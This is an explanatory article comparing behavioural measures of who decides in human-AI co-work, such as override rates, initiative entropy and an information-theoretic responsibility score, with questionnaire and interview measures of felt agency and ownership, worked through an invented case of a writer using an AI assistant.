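# Deciding and feeling in charge: behavioural and experiential measures of human agency in work with AI

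## Deciding and feeling that one decides

Human agency in work with AI is the part that people play in decisions when they and an AI system produce something together. Some researchers use behavioural measures, which are indicators of who decides, taken from actions, logs or outputs, such as how often a person overrides the AI's advice. Others take a phenomenological approach, meaning that they study what an experience is like for the person who has it, and ask whether people felt that they were deciding. One would expect the two approaches to give the same answer, and when they don't, it is hard to say who was in charge.

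An invented case shows how that can happen. A writer has to write a short opinion piece on whether her town should close its main street to cars, and has not made up her mind. Whenever she pauses, her AI assistant proposes a sentence, for a total of thirty. She accepts twelve unchanged, edits nine and rejects nine. She writes another nineteen herself, so the finished piece has forty sentences. One of the twelve, near the top, mentions the shopkeepers who would lose trade, whom she had not thought of. The piece goes on to argue against the closure. She later tells a friend that every decision was hers.

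*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) is a study of people who wrote with a deliberately opinionated AI assistant. The writers said they felt in full control because they could always edit the text, even though the assistant's suggestions set its direction.

### Conduct, influence and experience

The writer's software can log every keystroke, and anyone with the log can count her acceptances, edits and rejections. She had a veto, the power to reject, stop or undo what the AI proposes, and she used it nine times.

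The AI's influence is harder to establish. Influence here means the difference a party made to the outcome, compared with what would have happened without it, and the log covers only what did happen that afternoon. It doesn't show whether she would have thought of the shopkeepers on her own, or whether an assistant with the opposite leaning would have led her to the opposite conclusion. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, illustrate the same uncertainty with Peter, a member of a firing squad in which one rifle holds a blank. Peter knows whether he pulled the trigger, but he may never know whether his rifle held a bullet or whether that bullet hit the prisoner.

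A person can also choose freely without affecting the outcome. In *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023) had almost 500 undergraduates pick from two to five options in the hope of getting a short time period. In some scenarios the options hid different periods, and in others they all hid the same one, so the choice made no difference. The researchers compared the students' perceptions of control with a "make-a-difference" measure of actual control. The writer may have been in the same position as students whose options were all the same, without knowing it. If all thirty proposals leaned against the closure, rejecting one and taking the next changed the wording but not the argument.

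Researchers cannot learn what deciding was like for her from the log or from a comparison with other afternoons. They have to ask her, or infer it from an indirect measure such as temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. The experience also matters in its own right to people who design software. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) cites a well-known rule of interface design, based on the observation that users strongly want to feel in charge of a system. A designer could satisfy that rule without giving users any more influence.

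The distinction between deciding and feeling that one decides did not begin with AI. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, sorted more than 100 psychological terms using a distinction between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Research on human-computer interaction has mostly examined either control itself or the experience of it. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of 161 papers, distinguishes "material" agency, which includes actually controlling an action, from "experiential" agency, the sense of having controlled it. Eighty papers dealt only with material agency and 46 only with experiential agency. Just 33 discussed both, so about four in five could not have revealed a mismatch between them. Only 58 papers defined agency or autonomy explicitly.

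### The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes it from the facts of agency (who did what) and from judgements about those facts. In the simplest case, all three agree. A woman presses a switch and the light comes on, she feels that she turned it on, and she says so if asked. But people sometimes feel that they have done something they have not done, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome.

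For a long time the leading explanation of this experience was the comparator model, which grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to an internal model that predicts the sensations that will follow. The brain then compares the prediction with the actual sensations. If they match, it registers the event as self-caused, and if not, it looks for a cause elsewhere.

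Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen argued in 2008 that this mechanism explains too little, and proposed a two-step account. In the first step, the brain weighs several cues, including motor signals and sensory feedback, and produces a *feeling of agency*, the background sense of doing something. The brain tags an event as self-caused or not, without reflection or concepts. In the second step, the person forms a *judgement of agency*, a considered belief about who caused or controlled the event. The judgement starts from the feeling but also draws on other information. In *The experience of agency*, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) include context, background beliefs, social norms and the observation that one is the only person in the room. They also propose that the brain weights each cue by its current reliability, so that outside information counts for more when motor signals are weak or missing.

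People rarely notice the feeling while things go well. According to *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), they become most aware of it when an action fails to produce the intended result, because the feeling then weakens. When the writer presses a key and the grey suggestion turns black, she has no reason to notice the feeling. If the assistant had inserted a sentence she had just rejected, she would have felt the difference at once.

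Her remark to her friend is a judgement, which may draw as much on her idea of what it means to control a text as on the keys she remembers pressing. Writers differ on what control means, so two people can give the same answer for different reasons. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of co-writing with AI, some participants based their sense of control on how they handled the AI system. Others felt in control as long as they could write in their usual manner, and one felt "obviously still in control" because they had deleted a few sentences.

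The evidence for two separate levels is suggestive, but there is less of it than the popularity of the distinction might imply. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012) had 20 people press a key whenever they felt like it. A tone followed half of the presses, at random. After each press, participants reported when they had pressed, an indirect measure of the feeling of agency, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected a tone next time. The indirect measure grew stronger after longer runs of presses that had produced a tone. The ratings tended the other way, as when a gambler thinks that a run of red makes black more likely, though the predicted steady decline did not appear. Moore and colleagues concluded that the two levels are separable but unlikely to be fully independent. A weakness is that participants rated only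 their expectation of the next tone and were never asked whether they had caused the one they had just heard, which is what a judgement of agency is about.

Others dispute the theory itself. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) defends the comparator model and reads some of the data used against it as support. Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, goes further and doubts that the motor system produces any distinctive experience. He argues that the experiments do not make such a feeling more probable than a simpler view, on which motor control runs largely without consciousness. If he is right, the writer at her keyboard has no feeling of agency to measure, only smooth movement and a belief about it afterwards. His criticism does not apply to the judgement of agency, since people do form such beliefs and can report them, but claims about the feeling need more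 caution.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, points out that experiments have concentrated on the sense of causing an outcome and, to a lesser extent, of moving one's body, and have largely neglected the sense of having formed an intention and committed oneself to it. Kong considers this omission serious for generative AI, which can shape a person's intention even when the person still presses the button. The writer pressed the key to accept the text about shopkeepers, for instance, but the idea of mentioning them came from the AI. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of having made a decision themselves but leave their sense of causing the outcome intact. This prediction is a proposal for an experiment, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in control.

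One party can also make a decision that another carries out. The review of human-computer interaction research describes multiplayer games in which one player gave directions and another acted on them. It was unclear which player had more agency, because the first made the decisions but the second could see an effect on the game world. A writer who mostly accepts or rejects suggestions has moved closer to the role of the player giving directions, and a machine now does part of what used to give her the experience of writing.

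### Ownership and responsibility

Ownership is the sense that a piece of work is one's own. A ghostwriter may control every sentence of a footballer's memoir and never think of the book as his own. People can also feel ownership without control. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative work with AI, distinguishes the two because creators may feel that a piece reflects their taste and belongs with the rest of their work without feeling that they produced it. It also separates both from authorship, the willingness to claim public credit. In the literature on bodily experience, "ownership" means the sense that one's body is one's own. If someone lifts your arm, you still feel that the arm is yours, even though you did not lift it.

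Some of the confusion comes from how researchers use the word "agency". In 41 of the papers in the human-computer interaction review, agency or autonomy concerned outcomes that suit a person's values and goals, whatever part the person played in bringing them about. By that standard, the writer has agency over her piece if she agrees with it. She may well agree with it, but this doesn't show where the argument came from.

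Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. An editor who approves an article without reading it has no experience of deciding to print the false accusation it contains, but readers can still blame her for it. Control does affect blame. Bonicalzi and Haggard note that legal systems mostly punish people for actions that come from conscious intentions, and do not punish involuntary movements. But Haggard describes a verdict as a third-person judgement of agency, which can contradict the defendant's own account of the experience. If the claim about the shopkeepers turns out to be false, the writer will have to answer for it, and discovering that the AI had more influence than she thought would not excuse her.

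### Four combinations of influence and felt control

With ownership and responsibility set aside, influence and felt control remain, and each can be high or low.

| | High felt control | Low felt control |
|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | A cook tastes the soup, adds salt and gets the flavour she wanted. | A guest mumbles "maybe Thai?", the whole party changes its plans and goes for Thai food, and she feels that she had no say. |
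| **Low influence** | A child works an unplugged controller while her brother, with the other one, moves the figure on the screen. | A passenger on a bus looks out of the window while the driver follows the route. |

The cook's and the passenger's experiences match their influence. The same seems true of a musician quoted in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), who admits that "the plugin has most of the control". The child's and the guest's experiences do not match their influence, and these two mismatches make up the gap between behavioural and experienced agency. The creative professionals in *Who's driving?* (Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, 2026) may be in the child's position, since they call themselves fully in charge while describing extensive AI involvement. The guest resembles someone who settles what a long report will be about by typing a one-line request, and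 then feels that the machine did everything.

Both mismatches occur in extreme form in some patients. Haggard describes patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes. The hand reaches for nearby objects, and the patient experiences the movement as involuntary. More rarely, some patients with psychosis feel that they control events they do not affect.

The table is coarse, because influence and felt control both come in degrees and depend on what one asks about. The writer had a great deal of influence over the wording of her piece, having written nineteen sentences and reworked nine more, but she may have had little over its conclusion. When she says that every decision was hers, she might mean the thirty occasions on which she accepted, edited or rejected a proposal, and in that sense she is right. To place her with the child, one would have to show both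 that she felt in control of the conclusion and that the assistant had settled it. Comparing her confidence about those thirty decisions with her influence over the conclusion would produce a false mismatch.

Behaviour and experience are evidence about different things. Bonicalzi and Haggard report that some regard a sense of agency as necessary for being an agent at all, rather than a mere physical cause of what happens. That is a reason to put experience first, but people can also be mistaken about what they caused, which favours looking at behaviour. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* points out that nobody can calculate how much agency a person feels from how she and the AI divide the work. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of daily chatbot users, participants often linked their use of chatbots to a gain in personal agency. This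 perception helped to keep them using the systems, whether or not the systems made them more able to get things done. The study therefore calls for research on perceived agency and on its material effects. The child with the unplugged controller does experience steering, and a good description of her afternoon would include that experience as well as the fact that her brother controls the figure on the screen.

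## Measuring who decides from conduct

The log of the writer's afternoon contains thirty proposals, her response to each, and the nineteen sentences she wrote herself. Researchers can derive behavioural measures from a log like this by counting who starts each step, how often the person accepts or overrides the AI, and how much of the text comes from each side. They can also code what each contribution does, or have a language model read and label the whole session. These methods can give different answers for the same session, and a person can look firmly in charge on most of them while the AI has a large effect on the result.

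### Counting steps, acceptances and sentences

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, built an environment in which people and AI agents work together on tasks such as planning a trip, and either side can act at any time. A message counts as taking the initiative if it directs the work or establishes a shared understanding, and a language model does the labelling. The researchers combine the labels into a score called initiative entropy. With two parties, and p as the person's share of the initiative-taking messages, the score is

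−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score equals 1 when both sides take the initiative equally often, and 0 when one side always does. If every proposal and every sentence the writer began herself counts as a step, the assistant started 30 of 49, which gives 0.96. The score would be the same if she had started 30 and the assistant 19, because it measures only how evenly the two share the initiative. The count also depends on what triggers a step. The assistant made its proposals whenever the writer paused, so it may have got in ahead of sentences she was about to write.

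Counting moves can make a person appear to lead even when a model is recommending the direction. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models played a maze game with a human partner. Each side had a figure, and only one figure could move per turn. The model could move its own figure or let the person move, with or without recommending a direction. When the person's figure was closer to the target, three of the four models gave the person the first move in about 80% of games. Every time a model gave away the first move, it also recommended a direction, which the person was free to ignore.

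Li and colleagues point out that a high rate of human involvement can also have opposite causes. A model may turn to a person because the person is better placed to act, or because the model can't do the task. Their weakest model solved only 22% of the mazes alone, and it called on the person about as often whether or not the person was closer. Four of the researchers played the human part, so the study illustrates the problem but provides little evidence about how other people would play.

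The most common measures are the acceptance rate (the share of proposals a person accepts) and the override rate (the share the person rejects, changes or reverses). Researchers have to decide whether an edited proposal counts as accepted, overridden or both. A high acceptance rate may mean that the person wasn't paying attention or that the advice was good. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, therefore split the rate by whether the proposal was right. Accepting bad proposals is over-reliance, and rejecting good ones is under-reliance.

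The researchers tested this split on a simulated analyst choosing charts of data from a semiconductor factory. When the analyst knew nothing about the data, gradually raising its readiness to accept proposals from zero to the maximum increased over-reliance from 0 to 1 and reduced under-reliance from 1 to 0. The measure therefore recovered a disposition that the researchers had set, but no human took part in the test. The method also requires a standard of correctness, which an opinion piece about closing a street doesn't have.

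The same simulation shows why a falling override rate is hard to interpret. When the AI agent kept the analyst's earlier judgements, the number of corrections needed to reach a fixed standard fell from 2.18 to 0.70 over five sessions. The number did not fall when the agent did not keep them. The analyst had less to correct because their earlier decisions were shaping the proposals, but an observer who saw only the falling number might think the analyst was giving up control.

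Text share, the proportion of the finished work that came from each side, is easy to calculate but leaves out work that produces no text. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance programmers build web applications within either one or four hours, using AI tools of their choice. They compared the AI's share of the code with an estimate of the steps it had saved. If a programmer took n steps with AI and would have needed m without it, the offloading score is (m − n)/m. Someone who took 100 steps instead of 160 would score 0.375.

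| | One-hour limit | Four-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the code | 15% | 5% |
| Share of steps saved | 45% | 31% |

Both measures were higher under time pressure, but only the difference in steps saved was statistically significant. A programmer who asks an AI how to structure a database and then types the code by hand has handed over much of the planning, and text share would not measure that. The offloading score's weakness is that m is a guess, based on a language model's estimate of how an average programmer would have done each AI-assisted step alone. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible, but nobody watched the same programmers do the same work without AI.

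### Coding what each contribution does

Counting messages gives a new idea the same weight as a polite "yes", so researchers who study conversation often code each message by its function instead. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 224 students to invent a film plot in online groups of three. In 67 of the 97 groups, one member was an AI, which the researchers revealed only afterwards. Two raters gave each of the 2,879 messages one of seven codes: new idea, elaboration, challenge, agreement, integration of several ideas, reflection on how the group was doing, or off-task. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

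The codes showed a division of labour that a message count would have hidden. The AI made most of the challenges, and only humans commented on the group's progress. Jin and colleagues treat the codes as evidence of agency as it appears in conversation, and do not try to capture unspoken planning or longer-term intentions. If a student settled on an ending early, waited for someone else to propose it and then typed "yes, exactly", the raters would correctly code the message as agreement. Their near-perfect reliability shows that they read the messages in the same way, but it doesn't show that the codes measure control.

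### Labelling whole conversations

Coding 2,879 messages by hand is feasible, but coding hundreds of thousands of conversations is not. Researchers who want figures on that scale have a language model read each conversation and choose a label. One large study of this kind uses the Human Agency Scale, which Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, had designed for a different purpose. They wanted to know how much human involvement various work tasks require. The scale has five levels:

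- H1: the AI handles the task alone.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers used the scale to rate how much collaboration would be needed for tasks from their own occupations, and AI experts used it to rate what was technically feasible. The experts' agreement was only moderate, at 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

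Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, then applied the scale to 249,834 past Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool that has a model answer set questions about each conversation and releases only grouped results. The model classified 72% of the conversations as H4 ("human leads, AI assists") and 18.2% as H1 or H2. H1 and H2 together made up 58.7% of conversations about creating slide presentations, but only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. The researchers concluded that users mostly direct the AI as a tool and stay in charge of the work.

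The wording of the question gives some reason to doubt this. The label is "human leads", but the definition given to the model was "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task". A tenant might ask for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler, then supply the address and the date it broke. The AI needs those details to finish the letter, so the conversation fits the definition. But the AI chooses the arguments, the tone and what to demand. Such a conversation could be counted in the 72% even though the tenant made few of the decisions.

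Other results from the same study are mixed. In 41% of the conversations, users scored at the lowest level for breaking up the work, asking for the whole result at once. The researchers describe the prevailing approach as autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management. But users most commonly adapted the output substantially, whatever the stakes, and the share of conversations in which they used it unchanged fell from 21% for the most trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious. These last findings are better evidence of active involvement than the "human leads" label, because they concern what users did with the output.

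The researchers also checked whether the model applied the labels correctly. For each question, they compared the model's answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first. They revised the wording until every answer matched, but they used the same ten conversations throughout. Even ten new conversations would have been a weak test, since a model that mislabels a quarter of all conversations would still label all ten correctly about one time in eighteen. The researchers could not check labels on the Claude.ai conversations, because they never saw those conversations. They also note that the data exclude products such as Claude Code, in which an AI agent may work through many steps on its own. The 72% therefore describes chatbot use and may not apply to work with agents.

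### A responsibility score from information theory

None of these measures accounts for how far the advice determines what a person does. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed one that does, in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They use "responsibility" to mean a person's causal share in the outcome, not blame.

Take a loan officer who approves or refuses applications after seeing a system's advice. Call the advice Y and the officer's choice X. The measure rests on entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

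H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the officer approves half of all applications, an observer who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about the next decision. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the advice. Dividing one by the other gives the proportion of the uncertainty about the officer's choices that the advice leaves unresolved, and Douer and Meyer attribute this proportion to the person:

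Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

To calculate it from a log, one takes the uncertainty about advice and choice together and subtracts the uncertainty about the advice:

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

The formula has a misprint in the preprints of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), where the last term is H(X) instead of H(Y). The 2018 preprint has it right.

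Suppose that the system recommends approval for half of the applications and refusal for the other half, and that the officer follows each kind of advice 90% of the time. Out of 100 applications, there are 45 in which both say yes, 45 in which both say no, and 5 for each kind of disagreement. The calculation is then:

- H(Y) = 1, because the advice splits evenly.
- H(X) = 1, because the officer's choices also split evenly.
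- H(X,Y) = −2(0.45 log₂ 0.45) − 2(0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 1.47.
- H(X|Y) ≈ 1.47 − 1 = 0.47.
- Resp(X) ≈ 0.47 / 1 = 0.47.

If the officer follows the advice 99% of the time, the score drops to about 0.08. These scores are not shares of decisions. An officer who departs from the advice in one case out of ten scores nearly one half, because an observer who knows the advice still can't tell which case it will be. The misprint changes the score only when H(X) and H(Y) differ, and here they are equal. An officer who always refuses when told to refuse, and approves half of the other cases, scores 0.62 with the correct formula and 0.85 with the misprinted one.

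An operator can score 0 without anyone having done a bad job. Douer and colleagues describe a cheese factory in Israel where an alert tells the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, and operators estimate that they would be right 90% of the time from memory. If an alert sounds when the operator believes the container still holds milk, cleaning it anyway has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, because the operator's suspicion is so rarely correct. Checking costs about 748 shekels, mostly because it delays production. The cheapest policy is therefore always to obey the alert, and an operator who does so scores 0 despite having the power to override it.

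### Agreement without deference

Suppose a radiologist examines each scan and records whether she sees a tumour before she looks at the AI's answer, and over a year her answers always match the AI's. Anyone who knows the AI's answer can predict hers with certainty, so H(X|Y) is 0 and so is her responsibility score. A colleague who never looks at the scans and copies the AI's answers also scores 0. Another colleague tosses a coin for each scan and scores 1, because knowing the AI's answer does not help predict the toss. Douer and Meyer's model does not account for this kind of noise, and attributes to the human any variation that the system does not explain.

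The radiologist's score can be defended, because the measure concerns a person's unique contribution. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, explain that a score of 0 means the same outcomes would have occurred without human involvement. If the hospital had acted on the AI's answers alone, every patient would have had the same diagnosis. The same is true if it had switched off the AI and relied on the radiologist, so neither made a difference to the outcome. If it had switched off the AI for the colleague who copies, the diagnoses would have changed. The two doctors' final answers are identical in the log, although only the colleague deferred to the AI.

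A high override rate can also mislead. Someone who always does the opposite of what the AI advises has an override rate of 100%, yet the advice determines everything they do. The responsibility score is a better measure here, since it would be 0.

Recording what people think before they see the advice can distinguish the radiologist from her colleague. Padmakumar and colleagues list two measures of whether people then change their minds. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates, and is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who expects 200 guests, hears a forecast of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. These measures suit tasks in which people can form a view in advance. They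 fit the writer's case less well, because her opinion took shape while the proposals were appearing.

A randomised comparison can show a tool's effect on decisions without recording a person's first answer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial in which chance determined whether judges received an algorithm's risk assessment when deciding if a defendant must pay cash bail to be released before trial. Nothing else differed systematically between the two sets of cases, so a difference in the decisions would show the effect of the assessment. The assessments did not make the judges' bail decisions more accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge could agree with a tool in most cases and still decide almost exactly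 as she would have without it.

Randomisation shows the average effect of advice over many cases, but usually cannot show whether the advice changed a particular decision. The responsibility score cannot show this either. It requires many repeated decisions under stable conditions, and Douer and Meyer say it cannot be calculated for a single event. For single events, they propose comparing the person's final estimate of the situation with two others, one based only on the system's information and one based only on the person's own. The closer the final estimate is to the system's, the smaller the person's share of responsibility. This works for a fault alarm, where one can list the possible states and their probabilities, but it is hard to see how one would list them for an argument about a street.

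### One afternoon, several answers

The writer's log shows how much depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that the assistant started | 30 of 49 | 61% |
| Proposals she accepted unchanged | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Proposals she accepted, with or without edits | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Sentences that are the assistant's word for word | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Sentences that began as the assistant's proposals | 21 of 40 | 53% |

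Someone could cite the 30% as evidence that she led or the 70% as evidence that she didn't, and both figures would accurately describe the same afternoon.

None of the five figures takes account of what the piece is about, either. Suppose that after accepting the assistant's sentence about the shopkeepers, she wrote eight of her own nineteen sentences about lost trade. Text share counts all eight as hers. A rater using Jin and colleagues' codes would record one new idea from the assistant and eight elaborations from her. That describes what happened more accurately, but it doesn't show whether she would have thought of the shopkeepers without the assistant.

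Now suppose she had rejected the other twenty-nine proposals and written thirty-nine sentences herself. Her acceptance rate would be 3% and the assistant's share of the text 2.5%. On either measure, she would seem to have written the piece almost alone. But the one sentence she accepted might have introduced the subject that turned her against the closure. This is a realistic possibility, since Bhat and colleagues found that an opinionated assistant set the direction of people's writing.

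To measure an effect like this, researchers could ask many people to write about the same street, give a random half of them the assistant, and count the pieces that mention shopkeepers. If 60% of the pieces written with the assistant mentioned them, compared with 20% of the others, the assistant would have brought the subject into about 40 of every 100 pieces written with it, even if the writers kept few of its sentences. Assuming that the assistant put nobody off the subject, the chance that a writer who used it and mentioned shopkeepers did so because of it would be about two in three.

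## Asking people about their experience of deciding

A comparison of many writers could show that the assistant brought the shopkeepers into the piece, but not what it was like for this writer to include them. Researchers can ask her about that with one question that takes five seconds to answer, or spend 45 minutes on a single moment. The table lists the main methods from least to most detailed, with questions adapted to her case.

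| Method | Sample question | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | "From 0 to 100, how much control did you have over the piece?" | Straight after the session |
| Questionnaire | "How far do you agree: the decision whether and when to act was in my hands?" | After the session, or at any time if the items are about life in general |
| Ownership item | "How far do you agree: this piece feels like mine?" | Once she has finished the piece |
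| Thinking aloud | "Please say whatever goes through your mind." | Throughout the session |
| Sampling | "Just now, who was deciding what came next?" | At random moments during the session |
| Replay-cued interview | "You waited four seconds before accepting this one. What was going on?" | Soon afterwards, while she watches a recording |
| Micro-phenomenological interview | "When the grey sentence appears, what happens? And then?" | Soon afterwards, about one moment |

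### Ratings and questionnaires

A single rating captures a judgement of agency, and it is quick enough to repeat after every trial of an experiment. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which people rated how far they felt "in control" while playing a computer game, or how far their action had brought about an effect. However, one number has to cover the whole task. The writer responded to thirty proposals, wrote nineteen sentences and reached one conclusion, and she may have felt differently about each. A frustrating last five minutes could lower her rating. She may also be reluctant to give a low number if the piece has her name on it.

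Questionnaires use several items to measure how far people feel in control. Tapal and colleagues drafted 36 statements and kept 13, which 236 students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "I am in full control of what I do", and another is "While I am in action, I feel like I am a remote controlled robot". The answers formed two groups, which the researchers named positive and negative agency, rather than opposite ends of a single scale. The correlation between the two was only −0.39, and almost the same in a second sample of 408 people. So a person can report full control and still agree that their actions sometimes just happen.

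The scale measures people's general beliefs about themselves, not their experience of a particular session. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their scores were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.74. That stability is good in a measure of general beliefs, but it makes the scale a poor choice for studying a single session. The writer could fill it in before and after her session and get much the same score, whatever the assistant had done. The scale would be better used to check whether people who generally feel in charge also give higher ratings after working with an AI.

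Researchers can rewrite the items to fit a particular machine. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) turned the scale into six items about household robots, covering control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. In their statistical model, ratings on a five-point scale were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted on its own after the user had taught it than for one the user steered by remote control, and about 2 points lower for one steered by a hired operator. But the 21 participants had only watched a video and read descriptions, so they were reporting how they expected to feel. The researchers also averaged the six answers, which would hide it if someone felt responsible for a robot's mistake but had no part in the decision.

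A questionnaire can also separate experiences that a single question about "control" would combine. For *Developing the Sense of Agency Rating Scale (SOARS)*, Polito, Barnier and Woody gave a draft of their scale to 370 people who had just been under hypnosis. The answers separated into two factors, involuntariness and effortlessness. Accepting an AI's suggestion with one key is almost effortless, but it can be entirely voluntary. If the writer were asked only how much control she had, she might give a low number because the work was easy.

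Ownership items concern a person's relationship to the finished work. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people each wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach named Emma. Compared with the email, ownership ratings on a seven-point scale were about 1 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The kind of text may explain part of that drop, since nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI.

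A second comparison in the same study avoids this problem. Half of the participants received suggestions matched to a sample of their own earlier writing. They rated their ownership about 0.43 points higher than the others, although the share of AI text in their work was about 5 percentage points higher. Feelings of ownership may therefore depend partly on whether a text sounds like its author. If an assistant imitated a writer's style well enough, she could rate the piece as more her own despite writing less of it.

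### Four questions about one session

Suppose a researcher points to the sentence about the shopkeepers and asks the writer whether she agrees with four statements. "I caused this to be in the piece" is true, because she pressed the key. "I chose this" is also true, because she could have rejected the sentence, though she chose only from what the assistant offered. She might hesitate over "I controlled this", since she did not decide what the sentence would be about, and she might reject "this is mine". These answers are consistent, but a researcher who asked about only one statement could report almost any level of agency, depending on which one.

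Researchers themselves use "agency" and "control" inconsistently. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) note that people often conflate the two. Zhang and colleagues use "agency" to mean intentionally starting an action and directing it towards a goal, and "control" to mean the commands that carry it out. A participant who doesn't know this distinction may think a question about control refers to the buttons or to the result.

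*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* reports a study of creative work in which eight participants tried a system called the Proactive Co-Creator and answered several such questions about the same session. The system shows how it has interpreted a request before it generates an image, story or video. If someone asks for a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends, the system draws a diagram of the scene, with solid borders around what the person mentioned and dashed borders around what the AI has inferred, such as a patio. It also presents multiple-choice questions, with "You Decide" as one of the options. The person can correct all of this before the AI produces anything.

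After a ten-minute demonstration and thirty minutes of use, the participants rated the system's effect on four kinds of experience. The scale ran from 1 (diminished) through 3 (preserved) to 5 (augmented).

| Experience | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship | 2.75 |

On average, people reported more agency than usual and slightly less authorship. They were rating change from their usual experience, not how much agency or authorship they felt. A designer who normally feels powerless with AI tools could give a 4 after a modest improvement, while one who always feels fully in charge would have reason to give a 3.

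The averages also don't show that half of the participants reported high ownership and half reported low. One participant with low ownership had chosen from the AI's options at every step, but by the end he did not know whether the result was what he had originally wanted. A log of his session would have recorded a human decision each time. Another participant thought authorship doesn't change, because "I am still the author regardless". That answer seems to be based on a rule about who counts as an author, so we may learn little from it about how the session felt.

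People who gave high ratings for agency also tended to give high ratings for control and authorship, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.94. But of the six people who rated both control and authorship, five rated authorship between 0.75 and 1.25 points lower. Researchers who treated the items as interchangeable because of the high correlations, and dropped all but one, would miss this difference.

The researchers asked creators directly whether they recognised the result as their own, because felt agency does not reliably follow the division of labour. The case of their participant with the options supports this, as does the finding that people felt more ownership of texts that contained more AI writing. This is a good reason to ask people about felt agency, but it also means that their answers cannot be used to work out how much they contributed.

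The study is weak evidence that the system itself helps people feel in charge. It had no comparison group, and the researchers recruited all eight participants from their own institution, five of whom worked in AI research and engineering. Participants also learned before the questionnaire that it was meant to evaluate how the system affected their sense of agency, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

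### Following the session from the inside

People give ratings after the event, and each rating sums up the whole experience. Thinking aloud produces a running record, which can show the sense of agency changing from one minute to the next. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* cites a think-aloud study by Rafner and colleagues (2025), in which people's sense of agency rose and fell with how well they could steer the AI's output towards their original intention. But people can only say what they can put into words quickly, and talking may change the activity. This is a particular problem for writing, because the writer has to find words for her commentary and her article at the same time. Explaining why she likes a suggestion might also make her examine it more carefully than she would have in silence.

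With sampling, the software interrupts at random moments and asks a short question about the moment just before. This leaves the person little time to forget or tidy up the experience, and researchers can see how the answers vary over a session. But sampling can miss important moments, because they are often brief. If the writer worked for an hour and the software interrupted her six times, the chance of an interruption during the ten seconds when she considered the shopkeepers would be about one in sixty. More interruptions would improve the odds, but a person who keeps having to say who is deciding may start to decide differently.

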